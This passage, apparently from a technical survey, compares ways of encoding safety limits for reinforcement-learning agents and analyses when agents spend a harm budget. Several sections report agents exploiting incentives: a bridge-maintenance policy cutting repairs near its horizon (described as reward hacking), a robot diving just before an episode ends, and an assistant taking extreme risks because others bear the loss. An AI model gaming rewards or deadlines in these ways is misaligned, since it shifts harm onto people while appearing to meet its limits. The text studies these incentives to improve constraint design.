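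The reward machine has its own incentive problem. Each copy of the automaton carries a share of the reward, and when a copy splits, its share is divided equally. Ignoring the paper's allowance for noisy readings, each step outside the area halves the watching copy's share. After ten such steps, with every return on time, that copy holds 1/1,024 of the reward and the other copies have secured the rest. The robot could then leave for good and lose less than 0.1% of the reward still to come. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai prove that a policy with the maximum reward follows the rule with probability 1, but a trained agent that comes within 0.1% of the maximum might break it in every run.

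*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) sets a time for each subgoal before the run begins. For "eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B, and the policy learns to follow that schedule. The agent sees the time, its progress through the subgoals and a flag for each constraint showing whether the agent has broken it. In tests with ten formulas per environment, the best version succeeded in 87.5% of runs with a simple moving point, 86.5% with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot. Most competing methods stayed below 10% on the last two, although each had ten attempts per starting state and TGPO had one.

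Removing parts of the method on the moving-point tasks showed how much the reward and the memory each contributed:

| What the agent observes | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness score only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Score and constraint penalty | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | Score, constraint penalty and distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
| Time only | Score, constraint penalty and distance to subgoal | 47.5% |
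| Neither | Score, constraint penalty and distance to subgoal | 11.4% |
| Full method | All reward terms | 89.0% |

A separate penalty for broken constraints quadrupled the success rate, which fits the worry that a single minimum masks breaches while tasks are unfinished. But the penalty is smaller for later breaches. A constraint's flag never resets, so the agent loses 3 points at every step from the breach onward. In a run of 100 steps, it loses 243 points for a breach at step 20 but only 18 for one at step 95, and a second breach of the same constraint adds no penalty. The agent also sees the time, so it could learn to exploit this, though after any breach it can no longer earn the bonus for a clean success. Adalat and Belardinelli apply a fixed penalty for the rest of a run after a safety violation, which also penalizes later violations less.

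A third method enforces the formula during training instead of rewarding the agent for satisfying it. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a *shield*, a component that corrects the agent's actions when they would make the limit impossible to keep. The constraints are dynamic in that the places the robot must visit move around. For a single visit, the shield tracks the spare time

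$$b = \tau - \frac{D + v_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{v_{\text{robot}} - v_{\text{dist}}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the present distance to the target, $v_{\text{target}}$ and $v_{\text{robot}}$ the top speeds of target and robot, and $v_{\text{dist}}$ the strongest disturbance. With 40 steps left, a charger 12 metres away that can move 0.2 metres per step, a robot that can move 1 metre and a disturbance of up to 0.1, the robot needs at most $20/0.9 \approx 22$ steps and has about 18 to spare. When the agent's action would use up the spare time too quickly, the shield adds the smallest correction that prevents this.

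In one simulation, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of training episodes. In another, it had to visit a charger and also spend ten steps with each of two randomly moving targets at set times, and it satisfied the formula in 95.2% of episodes. Most failures were arrivals slightly after the deadline, which the shield allows when the robot can't move fast enough. The robot earned less reward than one without the constraints because it had to keep leaving the area where reward was available. The guarantee also requires simple motion, meaning the robot can immediately move in any direction, and known limits for every speed.

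Here, the shield keeps track of which visits are still due and how much time is left for them. The learned policy receives the current state but not this information, and its reward does not depend on the formula. Without the shield, the policy would have no incentive to recharge on time and no information about when the next visit was due.

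## One limit in three encodings

Suppose the courier may take at most three shortcuts a day. A designer can write this limit as a number, an automaton or a formula. Once a program has compiled the formula, the courier faces the same decision problem in all three cases.

### At most three shortcuts a day

The limit can be encoded as a number, the remaining budget, which starts at 3 and falls by 1 with each shortcut. A fourth shortcut makes it negative, which is a violation.

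Encoded as an automaton, the limit needs four counting states, $q_0$ to $q_3$, and a violation state. Taking a shortcut moves the automaton to the next state, and going the long way leaves it in the same state.

As a formula, with $s$ for "the courier takes a shortcut", the limit is

$$\varphi_4 = \neg F\big(s \wedge XF(s \wedge XF(s \wedge XF\,s))\big),$$

or "not eventually a shortcut followed later by another, and another, and another". The operator $X$ is essential here. "Eventually" includes the present step, so without $X$ a single shortcut could count as all four, and the formula would forbid every shortcut.

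A program can compile the formula as it did the grid robot's rule, by updating what the rest of the day must satisfy. Let $\varphi_j$ mean "fewer than $j$ more shortcuts". Taking the long way leaves $\varphi_4$ unchanged. After a shortcut, the rest of the day must satisfy both $\varphi_3$ and $\varphi_4$, but $\varphi_3$ implies $\varphi_4$, so the program keeps only $\varphi_3$.

| Shortcuts so far | Remaining budget | Machine state | What the rest of the day must satisfy |
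|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $q_0$ | $\varphi_4$ |
| 1 | 2 | $q_1$ | $\varphi_3$ |
| 2 | 1 | $q_2$ | $\varphi_2$ |
| 3 | 0 | $q_3$ | $\varphi_1$ (no more shortcuts) |
| 4 or more | below 0 | violation | false |

A program that didn't detect the redundancy would produce a larger machine, but could shrink it afterwards. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, note that each such machine has a unique smallest form. A correct hand-drawn automaton and a correct compiled one therefore shrink to the same machine, apart from the names of the states. The compiled machine's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, but is usually manageable.

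### Why the optimal policies are the same

Let $f$ translate each budget value into the machine state in the same row of the table, and treat everything below zero as one value. If a round costs $c$ and produces the event $e$, then

$$f(k-c) = \delta\big(f(k),\,e\big),$$

so the two records always stay in step. It follows that

$$P\big((s',k')\mid(s,k),a\big) = P\big((s',f(k'))\mid(s,f(k)),a\big).$$

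The augmented processes differ only in the names of their states. If they also have the same rewards and rules for ending the day, they have the same Bellman equations and optimal policies. For example, with two rounds and one permitted shortcut left, the optimal courier takes any saving above 0.5, the average offer in the last round. It does so whether it observes the number 1, the state $q_2$ or the formula $\varphi_2$.

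The equivalence holds for every policy, not only the optimal ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* proves that for any policy that uses the full history, there is a policy in the process with the budget added that produces each history with the same probability. Histories can be translated in both directions because the damage at each step equals the drop in the budget. The same argument works for the machine state. The encodings therefore allow the same distributions of total harm, and they remain equivalent if the designer limits the average harm or the chance of a violation instead of limiting the harm in every run.

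If late spending is optimal for the courier under one encoding, it is optimal under all of them. Changing the encoding can change the incentives only if it also changes what counts as harm, what the agent sees, what extra reward it gets or what follows a violation.

### Where the incentives can still differ

A designer might update the number for each second the courier spends in the crowded square but have the automaton count entries. A courier who gets stuck in the crowd would then use up much more of the number's allowance than of the automaton's. The two versions could also differ in what the courier observes, for example if only one shows how many rounds are left.

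Extra rewards can change the incentives even when the count is right. Suppose the designer adds a warning penalty of 0.2 when the machine enters $q_3$, the last state before a violation. In the last round, with one shortcut left, the courier would turn down any saving below 0.2, but without the penalty it would take any saving offered.

Refunds like those of Quint and colleagues avoid this, but a counting machine never moves away from a violation, so it gets no refund during the day. The designer must therefore refund the warning charge when the day ends. Otherwise, the courier's third shortcut incurs an extra charge.

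In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) work out when a different kind of extra reward changes the best behaviour. In their example, an agent stands between two targets in opposite corners of a grid. It earns $R$ for reaching either target and $r$ for each earlier move that brings it closer to one of them. Every move brings it closer to one target or the other, so the agent can collect $r$ indefinitely by stepping back and forth. The shortest path is best only if $r < R(1-\gamma)$, so $r$ must be below 0.1 when $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

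A numeric budget can keep falling below zero after a violation, so a designer can penalize each further shortcut. A single violation state doesn't distinguish the fifth shortcut from the sixth. But if the penalty is flat, as it is in Sauté, letting the number fall to −1 and −2 doesn't change the agent's incentives.

Trained agents could also differ because training may not find the optimal policy. A network typically receives the remaining budget as one input. Quint and colleagues instead give each machine state its own input and let the network compress these into a few learned numbers, two for a machine with five states. With a single input, what the network learns at a budget of 3 may carry over to a budget of 2. This could help, since a larger remaining budget never makes a safe action unsafe, but it could also blur the change between 1 and 0. Separate inputs make that change easier to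 represent, but the network may need more experience of each state. These effects on learning are plausible, but they would not change the agent's incentives.

### At most two shortcuts in any ten rounds

Now suppose the limit is two shortcuts in any ten consecutive rounds. A single total is no longer enough, because old shortcuts drop out of the count and the courier has to know when. Suppose courier A took a shortcut in the last round and courier B took one eight rounds ago. Each may take one more now, but A would then have to go the long way for the next eight rounds, and B only for the next one.

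It is enough to remember the last nine rounds, since the tenth is the one the courier is about to choose. Those nine rounds contain no shortcut, one or two, which gives

$$1 + 9 + 36 = 46$$

permitted histories, plus a violation state. Two of the 46 can share a state. A lone shortcut nine rounds ago doesn't prevent another one now, and by the next round it no longer counts, so it has the same effect as no shortcut at all. The remaining 45 states all differ in what they permit later.

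Engineers use limits of this form for control programs that can tolerate a few missed deadlines. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) represents these limits with automata whose states are strings of recent hits and misses. The software package WeaklyHard builds the smallest such automaton. For "at least one hit in any three", that automaton has three states, although two rounds have four possible histories.

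In general, a limit of $m$ events in any $k$ rounds needs $\binom{k}{m}$ states plus a violation state. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) gives the example of at most two missed deadlines in any 300, which works out to 44,850 states. Allowing a third miss would raise this to about 4.5 million.

With a limit of two events in 300 rounds, the designer can show the agent two numbers, the times since the last two events, instead of thousands of separate labels. The number of different situations is the same, but the observation is much more compact, and a network can treat similar times alike.

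Adding a second limit can make the machine smaller. If the courier may take two shortcuts in any ten rounds and three in a day, 20 states and a violation state are enough. One state covers the time before the first shortcut. Nine more record how long ago the first shortcut was, treating everything beyond eight rounds alike. After the second shortcut, another nine track how many rounds the courier must wait before the third, from zero to eight. The last state means the day's allowance is gone.

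An ordinary formula for two in ten has to list the ways in which two more shortcuts can follow a first one within nine rounds:

$$G\,\neg\Big(s \wedge \bigvee_{1\le i<j\le 9} \big(X^i s \wedge X^j s\big)\Big)$$

Here $X^i$ means "$i$ rounds later", and there are 36 pairs. Some logics count directly instead of listing the pairs. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) compares the number of events with a threshold. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator $C^{\tau}_{I}$ that requires a condition to hold for at least $\tau$ steps of the interval $I$. With it, the courier's limit becomes $G\,C^{8}_{[0,9]}\neg s$, meaning that in every ten consecutive rounds the courier goes the long way at least eight times.

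Chen and colleagues apply their operator to IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting generators to the power grid. The voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, and smaller excesses may last longer. They divide time into steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so this limit allows at most 16 steps above the threshold in any 600,000 consecutive steps. The smallest automaton for this limit would have about $10^{79}$ states, but a program can enforce it by storing the times of the last 16 steps above the threshold.

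### Degrees of harm and the order of events

Storing the remaining budget as a number works well when costs vary in size. If a shortcut costs 2.37 seconds of exposure, the program subtracts 2.37. A finite automaton needs a state for every total it distinguishes, so a ten-second budget measured in milliseconds takes 10,001 counting states. Coarser steps make the automaton smaller but less accurate. Rounding costs down can let real violations through, as in Quint and colleagues' force limit. Rounding up is safe but wastes some of the budget. With steps of 0.2 and a budget of 4, twenty costs of 0.01 use up the whole budget, although they total only 0.2.

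Rules about the order of events are easy to express as an automaton or a formula. For the warehouse robot's cold-store rule, an automaton needs only three states: "wet", "not wet" and "violation".

Linear temporal logic can't express every rule that a finite machine can. Suppose a button toggles a door that starts closed and must be closed when the shift ends, so the number of presses must be even. A machine with two states can track whether the number is even, but no formula in that logic can express this. Brafman and colleagues use a logic extended with regular expressions, which can express every rule that a finite machine can for finite runs.

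A designer can also combine a number with an automaton. The task monitors in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) have a finite set of states as well as registers that hold real numbers. For a limit of 60 seconds per shift in the cold store while wet, the states can track whether the robot is wet, and a register can hold the remaining seconds. *Beyond Hard Constraints* starts with a numeric budget and gets similar flexibility by letting the update rule depend on the state, the action, the next state and the current budget. Passing through a particular place could, for example, refill the budget.

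The table treats a compiled formula as an automaton and lists the use of a formula as a robustness score separately.

| | Remaining budget | Automaton, drawn or compiled | Formula as a robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to remember | How much harm it may still cause | The stage of the forbidden pattern | The worst margin so far, and any open deadlines |
| Size | One number for a total; several timers for a window | Four states for three a day and 45 for two in ten rounds, plus a violation state | One number for a plain "always"; possibly a long history for nested time limits |
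| Degrees of harm | Exact | Rounded to a fixed set of levels | Exact margins, but only the worst one counts |
| Order and timing | Neither, without extra memory | Order directly; timing by counting steps | Both, through the formula's operators |
| Signal before a violation | The number falls with each unit of harm | The state shows how close a violation is, but costs nothing unless the designer adds a charge | The score falls when the agent sets a new smallest margin |
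| Price of harm after a violation | Depends on the penalty; nothing extra if it is flat | Nothing extra if the violation state is absorbing | Nothing extra unless the new breach is deeper than the worst so far |

The last two rows describe common designs, and a designer can change most of them.

### Experiments that compare encodings

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) is the closest direct comparison. It attaches counters to a finite machine and lets the machine's moves depend on whether each counter is zero. The courier's daily limit would then need only one working state, one counter and a violation state, whatever the size of the budget. This would shorten the description of the limit but would not reduce the number of situations the agent faces, because each combination of machine state and counter value is still a separate situation.

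In the first experiment, an agent on a grid had to visit the letter A a varying number of times, then B and C, and then D as many times as A. One machine with a counter handled every case, while the finite-machine methods needed a separate machine and policy for each number. The agent with the counter also needed fewer steps of experience. In a second task, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee per item and deliver everything. A machine with three working states and two counters was enough, whereas the finite machine grew with the largest possible amount of mail.

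A third task required the agent to deliver exactly one item of mail without breaking anything. A finite machine was enough, and the two methods learned at similar speeds over ten trials. Bester and colleagues explain that the methods are equivalent on such tasks, which agrees with the argument about the courier. They also write that finite-machine methods can't solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state. That is true when the count has no upper limit, but a safety budget limits the count.

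Both methods can also reuse experience across different counts. After each step, the program works out what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state, and trains the agent on those cases too. The courier could therefore learn about having one or three shortcuts left from a single round with two left.

Levina and colleagues compared reward machines that use the distance to a target with machines that detect only whether it has been reached. The agents learned faster with the distance, but they also received different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. Bozkurt and colleagues also changed the memory and the reward together, and they removed the environments' own rewards, so the agents had nothing to gain from using up an allowance. Quint and colleagues kept the learner the same, but they compared showing it the machine state with showing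 it no state, rather than with showing it a budget number.

None of these experiments isolates how the encoding affects the use of the safety budget. No published test appears to give the same learner the same budget in two encodings and record when it uses that budget. Such a test would have to keep the rewards, the ending rule and the visible time the same, and change only the form in which the agent sees its past.

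## Working out and measuring when the agent spends

An agent that can see how much harm its budget still allows must also decide when causing harm is worthwhile. For the courier, a short calculation gives the best decision in every round. The optimal courier spends late in the strict sense, but a chart of its shortcuts over many days would slope downwards.

### The value of a unit of budget

Let $V(n,k)$ be the total time the courier can expect to save with $n$ rounds left and $k$ shortcuts still allowed, choosing as well as possible. A round begins with an offer to save $x$. If the courier takes it, the rest of the day is worth $V(n-1,k-1)$ on top of $x$. If the courier goes the long way, the rest of the day is worth $V(n-1,k)$. The courier should therefore take the shortcut when

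$$x \ge V(n-1,k) - V(n-1,k-1).$$

The right-hand side is the value of a unit of budget in the remaining rounds. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) derives the same rule for caseworkers who may override a recommendation a limited number of times. The rule also applies to any agent with a per-run budget, but if a harmful action uses several units or leaves the agent in a better position, the comparison has to include those effects.

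With a single unit, the solution takes a few lines. A courier with no units left saves nothing, so the lowest acceptable saving with $n$ rounds left is simply $V(n-1,1)$. In the last round, an unspent unit has no further use and the courier takes any offer, which saves 0.5 on average. With two rounds left, the courier therefore accepts anything above 0.5. That happens half the time and saves 0.75 on average, and otherwise the courier can still expect 0.5 from the last round, so $V(2,1) = 0.625$. In general,

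$$V(n,1) = \frac{1 + V(n-1,1)^2}{2},$$

which gives 0.695, 0.742 and 0.775 for three, four and five rounds. The table follows the courier through a day of five rounds.

| Round | Lowest saving accepted | Chance of spending, if the unit is unspent | Chance that the unit is still unspent | Chance that the unit goes in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 26% | 100% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.695 | 30% | 74% | 23% |
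| 3 | 0.625 | 38% | 52% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 16% | 16% |

If it still has its unit, the courier turns down a saving of 0.6 in the first three rounds and accepts it in the last two. This late spending is optimal. But the chance that it spends the unit in a given round falls from 26% to 16%, because on many days it has already done so. A plot of only the number of shortcuts per round would therefore not show that the courier becomes more willing to spend the unit.

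Late shortcuts also save less. The same trip through the crowded square saves 0.87 on average in the first round and 0.5 in the last. That is fine if the designer accepts one trip for any saving, but if the designer hoped the courier would reserve the square for worthwhile trips, the limit doesn't ensure it.

The courier spends late because the limit applies to each day separately. If the designer instead limited it to an average of one shortcut a day, the best plan would be to take every offer above 0.8 in every round, since five rounds with a 20% chance each give an average of one shortcut a day. A unit not used today would still be available on another day, so it wouldn't lose its value in the evening. The courier would save more time (0.9 a day instead of 0.775) and show no late spending, but it would take more than one shortcut on 26% of days.

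### Larger budgets

With more than one unit, the lowest acceptable saving depends on the time left and on the remaining budget together:

| Rounds left, including this one | 1 unit left | 2 units left | 3 units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.5 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds in each column fall towards zero as the day runs out, so a courier with a given number of units left is more willing to spend late in the day. But spending a unit moves the courier to a different column. A courier who starts with two units and accepts a saving of 0.6 in the first round moves to the column for one unit, where the threshold in the second round is 0.695. It would then refuse another saving of 0.6. Over a single day, the optimal policy can therefore look as if it is growing more cautious.

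For an agent that starts with two units, the chance of taking a shortcut is nearly constant over the five rounds, at 42%, 42%, 40%, 38% and 38%. These figures don't show the late spending because they average over different remaining budgets.

### What the opportunities look like

The courier's offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but other patterns of offers lead to very different timing. Suppose a shortcut saves 1 minute nine times in ten and 10 minutes otherwise, and the courier has one unit for five rounds. In the last round the unit will be worth 1.9 minutes on average, so the courier turns down every 1-minute offer until then. On 66% of days no 10-minute offer comes in the first four rounds and the courier spends the unit in the last one, so total spending does bunch at the end.

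Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all possible gains grow by the same factor, the thresholds grow by that factor too, and the chance of spending stays the same at every point. The timing depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. In their calculation with five overrides over twenty periods, the agent concentrates its spending in the final periods when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest. With a thin-tailed distribution, it spends at an almost constant rate.

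Their two-period case shows the size of the effect. The caseworker has one override, and in half of all periods an override would gain nothing. With a fairly thin-tailed distribution of benefits, the optimal caseworker uses the override in the first period 33% of the time. A moderately heavier tail lowers this to 28%, and the most extreme example lowers it to 0.6%. If the budget is a hard limit, a designer therefore can't make an agent more or less patient by rescaling its rewards. If the budget rests on a finite penalty, as in Sauté, rescaling the rewards but not the penalty changes their relative size, and the result no longer holds.

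Pokharel and colleagues also studied real caseworkers' decisions, using records from a homelessness service in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the prediction of a simple decision tree fitted to the same records. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October, the first month of the fiscal year. Using overrides early fits the model if the gains from them are thin-tailed. But they acknowledge that weekend staffing and the mix of cases could produce the same pattern. The model's fixed number of overrides also simplifies looser limits such as housing places and managers' patience.

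At the other extreme, every opportunity is worth the same. If each shortcut saves exactly 0.5, a single unit is worth 0.5 in every round, so the courier neither gains nor loses by waiting. Any timing is optimal, and chance differences in training may determine when the courier spends. Even slight discounting of rewards makes it best to spend at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a saving of 0.5 in the next round is worth only 0.495 now.

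### Reserves

An agent may also hold budget back because it might be *forced* to cause harm later. Suppose roadworks may close the long way in one round of the day. The courier learns of the closure when the round begins and must then take the shortcut. Under a per-run budget of one unit, the courier can't choose the shortcut in the first four rounds, since a later closure would force it to take another and break the limit. In the fifth round, if the long way is open and the unit is unspent, the courier takes any offer because no later closure is possible.

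In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the minimal budget for a voluntary shortcut is 2 until the last round, when it drops to 1. Waiting until the last round is the only way the courier can take voluntary shortcuts and still guarantee the limit. A log of those shortcuts would look like the most blatant hoarding, because all of them would fall in that round.

If going over the budget brought a finite penalty instead of being strictly forbidden, the courier would spend the reserve gradually as fewer rounds remained in which the road could close. An analyst who finds late spending in a trained agent should therefore ask what the agent might have been saving for. A courier who saves a unit in case of roadworks and one who saves it for a better offer behave alike on many days, but only the first provides the protection a designer wants from a safety margin.

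### Resets

Many limits renew hourly or daily, and any unspent allowance usually lapses. Just before a reset, a unit has no future value, as at the end of an episode. If the courier's single unit renews every five rounds, the optimal plan repeats the table above. The courier has a 16% chance of taking a shortcut in the last round before a reset and a 26% chance in the first round after it. It does both at about 4% of resets, so it sometimes takes shortcuts in two consecutive rounds under a limit of one in five.

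The effect is much larger when good opportunities cluster around the reset. Suppose the courier may take three shortcuts each morning and three each afternoon, with the allowance renewing at noon, and traffic makes the shortcut most valuable between 11:45 and 12:15. An optimal courier will save the morning's three for just before noon and use the afternoon's three just after. The reset and the cluster together allow six trips through the square in half an hour within both limits, which neither would cause alone.

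### Discounting

Sauté's formulation allows the designer to discount safety costs, which changes when the agent spends its budget. With a safety discount of 0.99, a harm at step 300 uses only about 5% as much budget as the same harm at the start of a run, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. One unit of budget therefore covers one unit of harm at the start, or about 20 units at step 300.

What the agent gains by waiting depends on how the reward is discounted. An opportunity that earns $r$ and causes harm $c$ at step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t r$ to the agent's objective and takes $\gamma_c^t c$ from its budget, so the reward per unit of budget is

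$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_c}\right)^{t} \frac{r}{c}.$$

If safety costs are discounted more steeply than rewards, an opportunity returns more reward per unit of budget the later the agent takes it. With $\gamma = 0.999$ for rewards and $\gamma_c = 0.99$ for costs, the same opportunity returns 15 times as much per unit at step 300 as at the start, so the agent has a strong reason to postpone harm. If only rewards are discounted, the agent has a reason to spend its budget early.

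Equal discount factors keep the ratio constant, so the agent has no reason to wait, but they still permit it to cause more harm later. The agent is indifferent between taking one harmful opportunity now and taking about 20 like it at step 300, though the difference matters to the people exposed to the harm.

Discounting also complicates the measurement. *Beyond Hard Constraints* divides the remaining budget by the discount factor at each step, as Sauté does, so an untouched budget of 1 reads about 20 after 300 steps. To hold the remaining budget fixed, an analyst should compare moments when the agent sees the same reading, because the reading measures how much harm the agent could cause at once.

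Sauté's experiments avoided these effects by using a safety discount of one. The formulation of Sootla and colleagues still discounts the task cost, so if discounting affected the timing at all, it favoured using the budget early.

### A shield that loosens

An agent may become freer to cause harm late in a run even if it has no plan to do so. The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* checks each action of a simulated car against an allowance. Leaving aside a tiny constant and a factor that tightens the allowance in dense or changing traffic, the allowance is

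$$\tau_t = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{steps left}}.$$

The shield tightens if the agent uses its budget faster than an even pace and loosens if the agent uses it more slowly. The paper's description of a shield that permits more early on and tightens as costs accumulate fits only the first case. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the allowance starts at 0.1 per step, so the shield blocks an action with a cost of 1. If the agent has incurred no cost by the time 10 steps are left, the allowance has risen to 1 and the shield permits the same action. If the agent has still incurred no cost by the last step, the shield would permit a cost of 10.

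The driving policy under this shield doesn't need to observe the budget or the clock, because it can propose the same risky action throughout a run and the shield will start to accept it. The shield cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007 in the paper's tests on four driving tasks, so the design may still be good, but those averages don't separate early steps from late ones. When an analyst finds more harm at the end of shielded runs, the first step is to compare what the policy proposed with what the shield allowed.

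### Experiments with a visible clock

No published experiment appears to sort a trained agent's safety costs by both the time left and the remaining budget. The best-known related experiments, now about eight years old, used agents that see only the time left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Fabio Pardo and colleagues wanted to show that such agents learn better, and their experiments also produced several clear cases of behaviour that changes as the end of an episode nears.

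The simplest case is the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in a place where it can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump it is trapped and receives a penalty of 1 on every further step. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump. The trap is as bad then as at the beginning, but the episode ends before any penalty is counted. An agent that can't see the time does best by never jumping, at least when the episode has three steps or more.

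In the Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot 50% of the time. Overtaking does so 80% of the time, but has a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is therefore better. With two steps left, staying is better, because the car can still overtake on the last step if it hasn't moved. Staying first gives a 90% chance of reaching the exit, while overtaking immediately gives 88%. So the best driver waits at first and overtakes only when time is short.

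Pardo and colleagues trained a neural network on this task with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and it learned to adapt its use of the dangerous action to the time left and the distance to the exit. Networks that weren't given the time learned fixed habits that differed between training runs. This is direct evidence that a trained agent, like an ideal one, can become more willing to take a risk at a given location as the end approaches.

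The most vivid case is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to hop efficiently and then throw the robot forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Agents that couldn't see the remaining time did not learn the dive. The result held on average over ten random seeds, so it wasn't a quirk of one network.

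All three agents could track time, but none had a safety budget. A collision ended the driver's chance of the reward, while the Hopper's fall carried no penalty because it came after the episode ended. The experiments support one half of the courier example by showing that a network can learn to treat the last steps differently, but they leave open whether it would learn how much a unit of budget is worth. They also suggest another danger. A budget would count the courier's late shortcuts, but even a perfectly enforced one would miss the Hopper's fall because it happens beyond the horizon.

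*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* gives a related theoretical example, in which a possible loss exceeds the agent's remaining budget. An assistant chooses between a moderate answer and an extreme one. The extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing 100 points of the user's goodwill, and its expected value is 4.5, compared with 7 for the moderate answer. But when only one round remains and the assistant has 10 points of goodwill left, it can't lose more than 10. With losses capped this way, the extreme answer is worth 9 and the moderate one 8, so the optimal assistant gives the extreme answer. The courier becomes less choosy because a unit is about to lose its value, whereas this assistant takes a bigger risk because someone else will bear most of the loss.

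### A policy that maintained bridges

*COOL-MC* (Dennis Gross, March 2026) is the closest study of a trained agent that sees both its remaining budget and the time. It analyzes a policy for maintaining three bridges over twenty years. Each bridge has a condition between 9 (excellent) and 0 (failed), which decays at random without maintenance. Every year the policy chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor work, major work and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The budget is 10 units for each four-year cycle, and unspent money doesn't carry over. The policy, a network trained with PPO for 10,000 episodes, sees the condition of the bridges, the remaining budget, its position in the cycle and the year.

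The reward for a year without a failure is $1 - c/12$, where $c$ is the money spent, and a failure ends the run. The policy has two incentives to spend less, because the budget is limited and each unit spent directly lowers the reward.

Gross's software followed every situation the trained policy could reach in the model and calculated the probabilities exactly, rather than estimating them from sample runs. The probability that a bridge failed within the twenty years was 3.55%, although a policy exists that never lets one fail. The probability that the remaining budget reached zero was about one in a million.

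To see whether the policy exploited the reset, Gross replaced its information about the position in the cycle with a fixed value and repeated the calculation:

| What the policy was told, in every year | Probability of ever exhausting the budget |
|---|---|
| First year of the cycle | 0.14 in a million |
| Second year | 1.5 in a million |
| Third year | 4.9 in a million |
| Last year, with the reset imminent | 0.42 in a million |

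The last row shows no rush to spend before the reset, but the timing of the reset makes this test weaker than it looks. According to the paper, the budget returns to 10 before the last year's cost is deducted. Spending in the last year therefore comes out of the next cycle's allowance, and the last chance to use up the old budget falls a year earlier. The probability did peak in that earlier year, but the differences are only a few in a million, too small to support a conclusion.

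A policy could also spend most of its money in every cycle and hardly ever be counted as having exhausted its budget. The trained policy's most common choice, in a third of the reachable situations, was minor work on two bridges and major work on the other, at a price of 4. Two such years take a full budget from 10 to 2, which is too little to make that choice again. The simulator then substitutes the first affordable option on its list, which would be to do nothing, and the budget stays at 2. A better test would compare how much the policy spends in each year of the cycle when the bridges are in the same condition and the same amount of money is left.

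The test of the twenty-year horizon gave a much larger effect. Gross altered the year in the policy's observation so that it was always between 16 and 19, within the last cycle. The probability of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. He interprets this as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy cuts back on maintenance near the end because failures after year 20 don't count. The horizon certainly creates that incentive, because a repair lowers the reward immediately and its benefit comes only in later years, few of which are left.

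The 7.54% failure rate shows what happens when the policy behaves for twenty years as it normally would only in the last four, so it isn't the rate for a real run. The altered observation may also have confused the network. A policy rarely, if ever, meets three nearly new bridges in year 16, and a network can behave unpredictably in situations it wasn't trained on. There are two reasons to doubt that confusion is the whole explanation. The alteration kept the year consistent with the position in the cycle, which the test of the reset did not. Gross also notes in passing that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline, which is a useful control if it means that he also tried pretending it was always an earlier cycle.

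These results come from one network trained with one random seed, in a model whose decay rates Gross says he largely made up. The money in this model also buys safety, so the danger at the end is that the policy spends too little, whereas with a safety budget, which permits harm, the danger is that the agent spends too much. The study adds to the courier and Hopper examples by showing that a policy with a budget and a clock can respond strongly to the clock while hardly exploiting the budget's reset, so an analyst can't infer one habit from the other.

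### Language-model agents shown what they have left

More recent measurements come from agents built on language models, which read their remaining budget as text. These budgets limit time, computation or the number of steps, and using them up harms nobody.

The cleanest comparison varies only whether the agents see how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes, with time passing at the speed of ordinary talk. Both copies knew the total time, and in half of the 600 negotiations they also saw the seconds left at every turn. They reached a deal in 32% of the negotiations with the countdown and 4% of those without it. For the same deadline and offer value, the odds that an agent accepted an offer were about six times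 as high with the countdown.

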